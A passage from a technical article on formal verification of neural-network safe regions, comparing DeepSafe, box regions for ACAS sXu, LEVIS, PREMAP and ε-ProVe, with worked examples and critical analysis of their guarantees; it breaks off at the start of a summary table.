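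Their 2017 text justifies this by stating that L1 distance is never greater than L2 distance, which is backwards. L1 distance is always at least L2 distance, because squaring |v₁| + … + |vₙ| gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms that are never negative. Their conclusion is still correct because any input within L1 distance r of the centre is also within L2 distance r, so the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball.

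The L1 ball is much smaller than the L2 ball of the same radius r. In n dimensions, the L1 ball has volume (2r)ⁿ/n!. In five dimensions this is about 0.27r⁵, compared with 8π²r⁵/15, or about 5.26r⁵, for the L2 ball, so the solver checks about 5% of the L2 ball's volume. The L1 ball extends a Euclidean distance r from its centre when only one input changes, but only r/√5, or about 0.45r, when all five change equally.

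Using the average distance from the centre as the radius reduces the coverage further. If a cluster's inputs were spread evenly through a five-dimensional L2 ball, their average distance from the centre would be 5/6 of the largest. The L1 ball with that radius would contain only about 2% of the inputs. Real clusters may be more concentrated near the centre, but a "safe" cluster in these results can still have most of its training inputs outside the verified region.

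A verifier could instead check the L1 ball of radius √5·r, which contains the cluster's whole L2 ball and has about 2.8 times its volume. A proof would then cover the entire L2 ball, but a counterexample might lie outside the L2 ball. Gopinath and colleagues chose the smaller L1 ball so that every counterexample would lie within the cluster's L2 ball. They acknowledge that a proof covers only the part they checked, and suggest using a verifier that supports L2 directly.

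### ACAS Xu as a test case

ACAS Xu, the aircraft system in these experiments, advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Katz and colleagues describe its seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to either side.

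Developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. To replace it, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, with the time limited to a few fixed values, so only the other five variables are inputs.

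This system is a convenient test case for region guarantees because an expert can interpret a region defined by five physical quantities, the original table supplies many labelled inputs, and mistakes could cause a collision. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can rule out a fault in a network with continuous inputs.

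Their own regions came from people who knew the system, not from clustering. For example, one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the user's own aircraft (low scores are good in these networks). Other properties require that an area on the map of advisories contain no inconsistent advisories.

The networks are small, but they were hard for the solvers of the time. Katz and colleagues gave six solvers eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial solver, was the next best and solved three.

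ACAS Xu has remained in use since then. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, count about 50 verified properties and note that the networks and properties have become a benchmark for verification tools. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed benchmarks for the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next inputs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the method could work on real-world networks. This is reasonable, but success with 300 ReLUs and five inputs is weak evidence about an image classifier with hundreds of inputs.

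Gopinath and colleagues describe their ACAS Xu network as having eight hidden layers with 300 ReLUs *per layer*, or 2,400 in total. Katz and colleagues describe the same array of 45 networks, but give each network six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total. The larger figure is almost certainly a misreading of a phrase in Katz and colleagues' introduction, "8 layers and 300 ReLU nodes each", where "each" refers to the networks and the eight layers presumably include the input and output.

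### What DeepSafe found on the aircraft network

Gopinath and colleagues tested one of the 45 networks, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input, averaging about 375 each, and 146 with a single input. Reluplex checked the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Outcome | Clusters |
| --- | --- |
| Reluplex ruled out every wrong label | 18 |
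| Reluplex ruled out some wrong labels and timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Reluplex timed out on every wrong label | 3 |
| Reluplex found a counterexample | 6 |
| No result reported | 4 |

The reported outcomes add up to 36, and the paper doesn't account for the other four clusters. The 40 clusters the solver checked were chosen by density and are less than 0.6% of those with more than one input. Finding 18 of the 40 safe therefore doesn't mean that 45% of all the clusters are safe.

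The developers of the networks considered a counterexample more likely to be a real error if its relative heading and both speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the query on two slices of each of the six clusters with counterexamples, letting only the intruder's distance and direction vary.

One slice fixes the heading and speeds at the centroid's values and keeps the radius r. The other fixes them at the cluster's most common combination. If that combination is at distance d from the centroid's values, the slice's radius is √(r² − d²), by Pythagoras' theorem. For example, r = 5 and d = 3 give a radius of 4. The search then stays inside the L2 ball, but it can reach inputs outside the smaller L1 ball of the original query. In the example, an input at L1 distance 4 from the slice's centre is at L1 distance at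 least 7 from the centroid.

The solver found counterexamples on at least one slice in four of the six clusters, and none in the other two. In some of the counterexamples, the network advised a strong left turn where the expected advisory was a strong right turn, or the reverse. The experts accepted the counterexamples as valid but judged them to be small or borderline cases of little importance. Their judgement is plausible if left and right turns are almost equally good at those points, but it has not been proven.

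The two clusters that passed on both slices still contain the original counterexamples, so they are not safe regions. Those counterexamples matter unless their headings and speeds never occur. An aircraft's heading and speed vary continuously, so a real encounter can easily fall outside both slices. The re-check is better understood as a way to sort counterexamples by importance.

The 18 successful proofs also depend on Reluplex's arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used rounded floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivot steps, which rewrite the solver's system of equations, their program measured the accumulated error and, if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, rebuilt the current equations from the original ones. They say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness. A wrong "no counterexample"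 result is much harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, which is easy to check by running the network on it.

All of these figures come from the 2017 version of *DeepSafe*, and the counts of 18 and 9 may not match those in the peer-reviewed version, which Gopinath and colleagues presented at a verification conference in October 2018. The 2017 abstract reported "multiple" completely safe regions and some that were safe only for specific labels. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version reports "many regions which were safe" on the same two tasks, ACAS Xu and handwritten digits.

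### Handwritten digits

DeepSafe was far less successful on MNIST. Gopinath and colleagues used L1 distance both to cluster the 60,000 training images and in the queries, citing evidence that it captures similarity better than L2 in high dimensions. The clustering produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image, averaging about 13 images each, and 3,029 with a single image.

Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters, again with a 12-hour limit for each. It ran nine queries per cluster, one for each wrong label, and found a counterexample in 88 of the 90. The two exceptions were in the two densest clusters, one in each, for the label with the lowest score at the centroid. No cluster was safe, and at most two had a targeted guarantee, because the paper doesn't report whether Reluplex proved the two remaining queries or timed out.

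Gopinath and colleagues converted the counterexamples into images to check them by eye. Their examples include images of a 1 that the network labelled 8, 4 and 3. This did not surprise them, since networks trained on MNIST were already known to be easy to fool.

The shape of the ball probably contributed too. An L1 ball limits only the total change, which an attacker can concentrate on a few pixels. If the images in a cluster differ from the centroid by an average of 0.03 per pixel, the radius is 0.03 × 784, or about 23.5. That is enough to turn 23 pixels from black to white, which could add a whole stroke. Some images in such a ball might not be the same digit. If so, the radius is too large for the hypothesis to hold, as well as for the network to classify every image in the ball the same way.

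### Adjustable radii

DeepSafe fixes a ball's radius before the verifier runs, so it would reject a whole ball because of one counterexample near its edge. Grese and Pasareanu instead describe using a verifier to find how far inputs can move from a cluster's centroid before the network's label changes, and using that distance as the radius. This method shrinks the ball until the proof succeeds.

Grese and Pasareanu expect these regions to be larger than those around individual inputs, because each comes from a group of inputs with the same label. This is reasonable if the centroid lies deep inside the area where the network outputs that label. But the verifier checks only the network, so a centroid close to a label change gets a small region however many training inputs surround it. The network's label may also stay constant well beyond the cluster, where no data support it. In that case,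 the cluster's radius is a useful upper limit on the region's size.

### Boxes from a lookup table

Clusters can also be boxes instead of balls. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, builds boxes from the grid points of a lookup table. The table comes from an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a variant for small aircraft, and has 121 million states. They trained 50 networks with 150 ReLUs each to imitate it.

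Their program first groups adjacent grid points that have the same advisory. It then builds boxes one point at a time, adding a point only if the smallest box containing it and the existing points contains no grid point from outside the group. Unlike the balls in the four-point example, a box therefore can't contain a known input with a different label. A box's limits are linear, which suits the solver. However, the networks use different coordinates from the table, so the program has to approximate two of the limits from the inside.

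The boxes also make the assumption about true labels much easier to defend. The table gives a state between grid points the advisory of the nearest grid point. For any state inside a box, that grid point is in the same box, so the state gets the box's advisory. If the table defines the correct answer, the label is therefore constant throughout the box. DeepSafe has to assume that the label is constant within a region, because labels are available only at separate points.

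Irfan and colleagues also replace the verdict of safe or unsafe with a robust volume ratio, the share of a box's volume on which the solver proves the expected label. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program cuts the box into four and checks each piece. It keeps cutting until a piece spans only 5% of the full range of each input. If a piece of that size still contains a counterexample, the program counts the whole piece as unsafe, so the ratio tends to be an underestimate.

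For example, suppose a box has one counterexample in a corner, and the program proves three of the box's four quarters. If it then splits the last quarter into four, proves three of those pieces and stops, the ratio is 3/4 + 3/16, or about 94%. DeepSafe would record the same box as a failure.

The team left out five networks whose training data contained only "clear of conflict". From the other 45, they sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total. The verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, resolved every sampled box, taking a median of three seconds per box. The median ratio across the 45 networks was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%. The ratio was above 95% in 41 networks, but only 67.03% in one. Marabou found counterexamples in every network.

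These results are much more informative than DeepSafe's because the sample is random and large, but the percentages apply only inside the boxes. Neighbouring boxes don't touch, since each ends at its own outermost grid points. If boxes with five grid points along each side filled a five-dimensional grid, each would cover four steps out of five in every direction, so together they would take up 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the volume. Many of the gaps contain real boundaries between advisories, where no single label is correct. Others lie between boxes with the same advisory, and Irfan and colleagues left those for later work.

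The table may not be the best standard of safety, either. Irfan and colleagues tracked every position that two aircraft could reach if one followed the advisories, assuming constant speeds, exact turns and an intruder that flew straight. They could prove that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation if the advisories came from the networks, but only 781 feet if they came from the table. Anything below 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the researchers allowed errors of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates, they could no longer prove 500 feet for either. An advisory that differs from the table's is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and a network can fail a region check without causing a near collision in the model with exact turns.

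### Dense clusters, sparse data and high dimensions

Checking the densest clusters first makes sense if the aim is to avoid false alarms, because where many inputs with one label lie close together, a different label from the network is probably an error. Gopinath and colleagues disregard sparse clusters for this reason. But a network has usually learned the dense areas best, so the selection may well favour clusters that are likely to pass. Areas where training data were scarce go unchecked, though a proof may be most valuable there.

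The formula n/r is also a rough measure of density, because it ignores the number of dimensions. For example, a cluster of 400 inputs with an average distance of 0.2 scores 2,000, while a cluster of 100 inputs with an average distance of 0.1 scores 1,000, so the larger cluster ranks first. But in five dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 1/32 of the volume, so the smaller cluster has eight times as many inputs per unit of volume. If the inputs come from a regular grid, density is a better indication of the grid's spacing than of how certain the labels are.

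Gopinath and colleagues propose using the neglected small clusters in sparse areas to decide where to collect more training data. They also suggest using other methods to test individual inputs near the edges of clusters, where they expect the network to be less accurate. Both proposals target places that DeepSafe skips, but neither would provide a guarantee for them.

Unrepresentative data, which caused the invalid safety regions described earlier, are harder to deal with. Gopinath and colleagues defend the method by arguing that clustering only has to be reliable close to known inputs and need not replace the classifier everywhere. This argument is convincing for a small, tight cluster but weaker for a large one, where an input can be inside the ball and still far from every labelled example. Measuring the distance from randomly sampled points in the ball to their nearest labelled inputs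 would at least reveal such gaps, and this is easy in five dimensions.

In high dimensions, the clusters split into much smaller ones. Single-input clusters made up 40% of the digit clusters but only 2% of the aircraft clusters. This is partly because k-means compares images by pixel distance. Two images of the same 7 can differ in many pixels if one is shifted slightly to the side, while a 1 and a 7 written in the same position may differ only in a short stroke. K-means therefore groups images with different labels and has to keep splitting them. Irrelevant input features make this worse because they count towards the distance as much as relevant ones.

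Gopinath and colleagues suggest clustering at a higher level of abstraction, using fewer and more relevant attributes. The later layers of a network could supply these, since they tend to bring images of the same class closer together. But the regions would then depend partly on the network under test. If the network mistakenly represents some 1s like 7s, a ball around a cluster of 7s may include them. A ball in a later layer also corresponds to a set of images with no simple shape, so a person would find it much harder to judge whether one label is correct for all of them.

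## Computing safe regions from the network itself

Clustering chooses a ball from the data before any verifier is run on the network. Another approach starts from the desired output and searches for the inputs that produce it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call this backward analysis in *When to Trust AI*. The more common forward analysis starts from a set of inputs and checks their outputs.

Backward methods can find a region without labelled data, but for a classifier they show only that the region is label-constant, even though the papers call such regions "safe" or "verifiable". Some requirements don't involve a true label. For example, a network that sets a power station's output may be required to keep it below a physical limit.

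### The largest ball around a centre

Let g(x) be the margin of the expected label over one wrong label. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, starts from a centre c and solves

minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

The solution x* is the violating input nearest to c, so its distance r = ‖x* − c‖ is the largest valid radius. Every input closer to c than r has a positive margin, and any ball around c with a larger radius contains x*. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call r the maximal safe radius.

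In the small network from the first section, the maximal safe radius around 0 is 4/3.

As with region checks, each wrong label requires solving one such problem. The smallest resulting distance is the radius within which the label stays constant. Each other distance gives a targeted guarantee in the pairwise form and may be much larger. To solve a problem exactly, Chehade and colleagues use the mixed-integer encoding described earlier.

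### Moving the centre

A ball is small if its centre lies near a violation, so LEVIS includes a search, LEVIS-α, that moves the centre. Suppose the inputs that meet the requirement are the numbers between 0 and 10, and the search starts at 2. The nearest violation is at 0, which gives a radius of 2. In the opposite direction, the first violation is at 10. LEVIS-α moves the centre to the midpoint of the two violations, 5, and the radius grows to 5.

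With more inputs, LEVIS-α looks for pairs of violations in several perpendicular directions and moves the centre to the average of them all. It repeats this until the radius hardly changes. Chehade and colleagues state that for any bounded region, the balls converge to one that touches the region's boundary at two nearly opposite points, but their proof covers only convex regions. They note that if a narrow passage joins two wide areas, the centre may jump back and forth between them forever, although they expect this to be rare.

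A ball that touches a region's boundary at two opposite points is not always the largest that fits inside. Under L1 distance, for example, balls are diamonds. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diamond with centre (0.1, 0.8) and radius 0.1 touches the left side at (0, 0.8) and the sloping side at the opposite point, (0.2, 0.8). The largest diamond in the triangle has centre (1/3, 1/3) and radius 1/3. A search that used only the horizontal pair of violations would stay at the small diamond. Adding the vertical pair would move the search away, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the final ball is the largest.

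### Collecting many balls

A second search, LEVIS-β, collects many balls instead of a single large one. After finding a ball, it picks a direction and finds the first violation in that direction. It then moves from the centre towards the violation until it reaches a point outside all the balls found so far, which becomes the next centre. This point meets the requirement because every point between the old centre and the first violation does. If a ball is too small to be useful, LEVIS-β restarts from a random valid input elsewhere, which helps it reach separate parts of the region.

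By the union property, the collected balls form one verified region for the same label. Chehade and colleagues intend LEVIS-β to capture the whole valid region, but they don't prove that it does or measure how much of the region it covers. The balls can overlap, so adding their volumes could overstate the coverage.

### What the faster solver gives up

Mixed-integer programs take longer to solve as the number of ReLUs grows, so Chehade and colleagues also built a faster solver. It writes the input of each ReLU as p − q and its output as p, where p and q are at least zero and their product is zero. This describes a ReLU exactly, because only one of them can be positive. The solver then allows the product to be as large as 0.00001, which turns the on-or-off choice into a smooth problem. It uses gradients to find a nearby solution.

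In that solution, most ReLUs are clearly on (p is positive) or clearly off (q is positive). The solver fixes those states and uses a small mixed-integer program to choose the rest. If the nearest violation requires a different state for any of the fixed ReLUs, the solver misses it and reports a radius that is too large.

For example, suppose a network violates the requirement at −1 and at 2. A solver that starts from the centre 0 and finds only the violation at 2 would report a radius of 2, and the resulting ball would contain the violation at −1. The solver can therefore report an unsafe region as safe, whereas loose bounds in an ordinary incomplete verifier only make it fail to prove that some safe regions are safe. Chehade and colleagues compared the fast solver with an exact one and reported a gap of at most 0.004, but this doesn't guarantee a small gap on problems they didn't test. Running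 a complete verifier once on the final ball would establish whether it contains a violation.

### Results for power grids and images

The power-grid networks had fewer than 100 neurons and took three inputs, the electricity demand at three places. They predicted how much each of three generators should produce, and the predictions had to keep every generator within its limit. These networks were small enough for the exact solver.

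| Distance | Radius from a Lipschitz bound | Exact radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | 4.52 | 16.24 |
| L2 | 12.88 | 28.12 |
| L1 | 4.80 | 47.28 |

The exact L2 radius is √3 times the L∞ radius, and the L1 radius is nearly three times the L∞ radius. We would expect these ratios if the nearest violation changes all three demands by about the same amount, here 16 megawatts.

Chehade and colleagues chose L∞ for the later searches, partly because cubes leave smaller gaps between them. They also describe the L∞ ball as the largest by volume, but the radii in the table imply that the L1 ball is larger. A cube with a half-width of 16.24 has a volume of about 34,000, while an L1 ball with a radius of 47.28 has a volume of about 141,000. They trained five networks, so their statement may be based on a picture of a different network from the one in the table.

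Moving the centre with LEVIS-α made the radius three to nine times as large as the baselines' radii. In one run, LEVIS-β collected 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. If the balls are cubes, the largest has about 177,000 times the volume of one with the median radius, so the number of balls is almost useless for judging coverage. Most of the small balls lay near the edges of the valid region.

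For images, Chehade and colleagues used the faster solver. On handwritten digits it took 1.34 seconds per problem, compared with 10.48 for a mixed-integer solver, and on small colour photographs it took 5.96 seconds, compared with 17.47. They give the network's size as 894 neurons, which for digits matches 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 and ten outputs, so the solver had to handle only 100 ReLUs. For one test image of a 7, the nearest violation was an image 0.1 away that the network labelled a 3. Most of the balls LEVIS-β found for digits had radii below 0.07, so a possible error of 0.004 in the radius matters more here than in the power grid.

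### Regions from activation patterns

Balls fit the valid region poorly because the region usually has flat sides and corners. In a ReLU network, the inputs that receive a given label form a collection of polytopes. Each polytope comes from one activation pattern, which is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off.

A ReLU in the first layer has input w·x + b, so it is on when w·x + b ≥ 0. The points x that satisfy this condition form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The ReLU is off on the other side. Once the pattern fixes every state in the first layer, the layer's outputs are affine functions of x. The inputs to the second layer are then affine in x too, so each state there adds another half-space. The same reasoning applies to each remaining layer. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so the inputs with one complete pattern form a convex region.

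Every margin is also affine on this region. Requiring the expected label to score higher than a wrong one therefore adds one more half-space constraint, and the final region is still convex. No step uses an approximation, so the network gives the expected label everywhere in the final region.

The XOR network described earlier has two such regions for class 0. With s = x₁ + x₂, it computes h = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) and outputs class 0 when h is below 0.5. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is always on. If the second is off, h = s, so the region is the corner of the square where s < 0.5. If the second is on, h = 2 − s, so the region is the opposite corner, where s > 1.5.

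In 2019, Gopinath and other researchers introduced Prophecy, a tool that infers properties of a network from its activation patterns. A simple way to obtain a pattern is to run the network on a known input and record whether each ReLU is on or off. The inputs that produce the same pattern form a region containing the known input, but this region may be tiny because it excludes any input that switches even one ReLU.

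Leaving some ReLUs free makes the region larger but harder to analyze. If the pattern fixes only ReLUs in the first layer, the region is still convex, but the margins are no longer affine on it, so a verifier has to prove the label. If the pattern fixes a ReLU in a later layer but leaves free the ones it depends on, the region may not even be convex. For example, if a further ReLU in the XOR network receives 0.5 − h, requiring only this ReLU to be on selects both corners of the square.

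Listing every pattern would give the exact set of inputs for a label, but the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an existing exact method took an average of 53 minutes on a network with only 20 ReLUs and two inputs, and 106 minutes on networks with 21 ReLUs and four inputs. PREMAP avoids most of this work by computing an approximation instead.

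### Preimages from linear bounds

The preimage of an output condition is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy that condition. PREMAP computes part of the preimage inside a box. It extends a method from *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023).

The basic step replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then

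α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Passing such lines back through the network produces an affine function that is never greater than the margin on the box. Wherever this function is at least zero, the margin is too. That part of the box is a polytope, and apart from ties, the expected label beats the wrong one throughout it. With several wrong labels, PREMAP computes one such function for each and keeps the part of the box where all of them are at least zero.

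Consider a network on the unit square whose margin is

g = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The margin is negative only in the corner triangle where x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which has area 0.125, so the exact preimage has area 0.875. An ordinary verifier would report that the square fails, because the margin at (1, 1) is −0.5.

On the whole square, the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1. The upper line is therefore (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the margin is at least 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2. This proves that the margin is non-negative where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which is half of the square.

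Now cut the square at x₁ = 0.5. The ReLU's input has a narrower range in each half, so the line fits more closely.

| Part of the square | Range of the ReLU's input | Lower bound on the margin | Where the bound is at least zero | Area proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | [−1, 1] | 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
| Left half | [−1, 0.5] | 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/3 | Everywhere | 0.5 |
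| Right half | [−0.5, 1] | 0.5 − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)/3 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.25 | 0.25 |

A single cut raises the proved area from 0.5 to 0.75, or from 57% to 86% of the preimage. A single split on the ReLU instead gives the exact preimage. The margin is 0.5 where the ReLU is off and 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ where it is on. Across these two activation regions, the margin is positive over a total area of 0.875.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never makes the verified part smaller, provided the program doesn't also re-tune the lines by random sampling. This is because a smaller box gives tighter limits on every neuron, which bring the lines closer to the ReLU. A user can therefore stop at any time and keep a valid result.

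The order of the splits matters a great deal, so PREMAP samples random points to estimate how much of the preimage is still unproved in each piece, then splits the piece where that amount is largest. It also adjusts the values of α to enlarge the polytopes. With few inputs, it splits on the input expected to give the most progress. With hundreds of inputs, this takes too much computation, so it splits on ReLUs instead. In one test on a small controller with four inputs, splitting on inputs took 3 polytopes to reach the target, compared with 106 when splitting on ReLUs.

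### Under-approximations and over-approximations

The polytopes so far are an under-approximation of the preimage, since they contain only inputs from it. Replacing the lower bound on the margin with an upper bound gives an over-approximation, which contains the whole preimage and possibly other inputs. Only an under-approximation guarantees that every input in it receives the expected label.

In the example, taking α = 0 gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the margin everywhere, so the over-approximation is the whole square, including the corner (1, 1), where the network is wrong. The same effect occurs in *PREMAP* with a network that classifies points by which of four parking lots they lie in. The first lot is the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 1, but its initial over-approximation contains the point (0.5, 1.1), which is outside the lot.

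An over-approximation can still support a targeted guarantee if it covers the preimage of the *wrong* label. If a set contains every input that the network labels "red", the network never outputs "red" outside that set. This is the output form of targeted robustness. The region outside the set may not be convex, though, so it may be awkward to describe.

### How much PREMAP covers

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on the parking task, on a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft (VCAS), on three simulated controllers and on a digit classifier. They set it to stop once its polytopes covered a target share of the preimage, 90% for parking and VCAS and 75% for the others. The shares in the table therefore mostly reflect these targets, and the time and number of polytopes show how hard each task was.

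| Task | Inputs | ReLUs in hidden layers | Polytopes | Share of preimage | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking, average | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS, average | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
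| Digits, L∞ radius 0.07 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 40 | 75.6% | 29.0 s |
| Digits, L∞ radius 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

The parking result took about a second, compared with 53 minutes for the exact method. For the controllers, the table gives results for the largest of the three input regions tested. In a test on the formation-flying controller, PREMAP covered 76.5% of the preimage in 13 seconds, while Invprop, an earlier program for the same task, covered 44.1% in about six minutes.

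The digit results apply to a ball around one image, not to all possible digits. At a radius of 0.06, the polytopes covered an estimated 100% of the ball. Larger balls were much harder to cover, and changes confined to a small patch could be harder still. When an attacker could set any pixels in a central 4-by-4 patch, PREMAP covered only 42.7% of the preimage after more than eight minutes.

The polytopes are proved safe, but these percentages are estimated from samples. At a radius of 0.04, a leading verifier returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP produced two polytopes in three seconds that covered 100% of the ball, up to sampling error. This doesn't prove that the whole ball is safe, because a few violations could remain in a sliver too small for the samples to hit, and attackers look for such places.

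### Proving a percentage

Volumes make it possible to prove a weaker kind of property, which Zhang and colleagues call quantitative. A network satisfies such a property if at least a share p of the volume of an input region gives the required output. PREMAP's polytopes don't overlap, so their volumes can be added. If the total is at least p times the volume of the region, the property holds. An over-approximation can't prove that the property holds, because it may include inputs that don't give the required output.

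In one VCAS scenario, the other aircraft is below and descending while the user's aircraft climbs, so the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to find that the network gives this advisory on at least 90.8% of the region. For a spacecraft that is descending too fast, PREMAP took 429 seconds to show that the controller fires the main engine on 90.0% of the region.

Zhang and colleagues describe these guarantees as exact, but their algorithm stops based on whether an *estimated* volume meets the threshold. With a result of 90.0% for a threshold of 90%, even a small overestimate could mean that the true volume falls short. Calculating the volume of each polytope exactly would show whether it does, though this takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Even an exact figure would not show how the classifier behaves on the other 10%.

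### Why listing every safe region is hard

*PREMAP* measures how much of a region is valid, while Marzari, Corsi and colleagues set out to list all the valid parts. They show that this problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"). Their paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2024.

The class #P consists of counting problems. Suppose a logical formula has three true-or-false variables, which gives eight combinations of values. Deciding whether any combination makes the formula true is a problem in NP, and counting the combinations that do is a problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a nonzero count means that such a combination exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

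Earlier work showed that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-hard for neural networks. A complete list of the regions would also give the count, so listing them is #P-hard too. Marzari and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee a count that is even within a constant factor of the correct one.

One exact method runs a complete verifier on a box, halves the box if it contains both valid and violating inputs, and repeats this on each half. It is slow, taking 234 minutes on one network with two inputs and 64 ReLUs.

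### Sampling with tolerance limits

Marzari and colleagues' program, ε-ProVe, replaces the verifier with random samples. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box and records the lowest and highest margins. It lists the box as safe if the lowest margin is at least zero, and as unsafe if the highest is below zero. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, until the pieces reach a minimum width ε.

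The guarantee relies on tolerance limits, a statistical result from 1942. Suppose less than a fraction R of a box's volume is valid. Each random sample then has a chance below R of being valid, so the chance that all n independent samples are valid is below Rⁿ. If all n are valid, we can claim with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the box's volume is valid. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works.

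For R = 0.99 and a confidence of 99%, we need 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.01. The smallest number of samples n that satisfies this is 459, since 0.99ⁿ is about 0.01002 for 458 samples and 0.00992 for 459. So if 459 independent samples are all valid, we can claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box is valid.

This claim can hold even when the region contains infinitely many counterexamples. Suppose the network fails on the strip of the unit square where x₁ is above 0.995. The strip covers 0.5% of the area, so 459 samples all miss it with probability 0.995⁴⁵⁹, or about 10%. If they do, ε-ProVe lists the square as safe. At least 99% of the square is valid, as claimed, but a verifier would find a counterexample in the strip.

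In higher dimensions, the region where failures are permitted can be wide even when its volume is small. In a box with 22 inputs, a smaller box that is 78% as wide in every direction takes up only 0.78²², or 0.4%, of the volume. The network could fail everywhere in the smaller box and still satisfy a guarantee that 99.5% of the larger box is valid.

The confidence also depends heavily on the number of samples. Marzari and colleagues illustrate their program with a box they call "completely safe" after two samples. By their formula, two valid samples give only about 2% confidence that 99% of the box is valid.

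### Many boxes and the results

Each additional box is another chance for an error, so ε-ProVe needs more samples per box when it returns more boxes. Marzari and colleagues calculate that about 3,250 samples per box are enough for 99.9% confidence that every box is at least 99.5% valid, for up to 10,000 boxes, and they used 3,500.

Their calculation counts only the boxes the program returns, but any box it tests could pass by luck, including those it later splits. With 3,500 samples, a bad box has less than a 1 in 41 million chance of passing, so the overall confidence of 99.9% holds for up to about 41,000 tests. The extra samples leave a comfortable margin unless the program tests far more boxes than it returns.

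| Network | Inputs | Boxes listed as safe | Share of domain | Time | Share by another method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network A | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact, 234 min) |
| Small network B | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact, 196 min) |
| Robot navigation A | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) |
| Robot navigation B | 22 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (sampled) |
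| ACAS Xu A | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) |
| ACAS Xu B | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (sampled) |

The robot must not move forward when an obstacle is in front of it. In an earlier version of the paper, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define this requirement as the forward action scoring lower than at least one of two alternatives. Because it doesn't matter which alternative scores higher, the requirement is a targeted guarantee in the output form.

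The program missed at most 4.24% of the valid volume, relative to the other methods. For the two networks where it listed the entire domain as a single safe box, a formal verifier confirmed that no violation exists.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much of the valid region ε-ProVe finds, but the theorem requires 1 − R to be smaller than εᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and each input ranges from 0 to 1. With R = 99.5%, ε must be above 0.07 for two inputs, 0.35 for five and 0.79 for 22. The last figure rules out halving each input's range even once. So for the larger networks, the evidence of good coverage comes from the experiments, not the theorem. The guarantee about violations inside the listed boxes doesn't depend on this condition.

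### Choosing a method

| Method | Shape | Guarantee | Main cost | Inputs in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEVIS, exact solver | Balls | Every input inside the ball | One optimisation per centre and wrong label | 3 |
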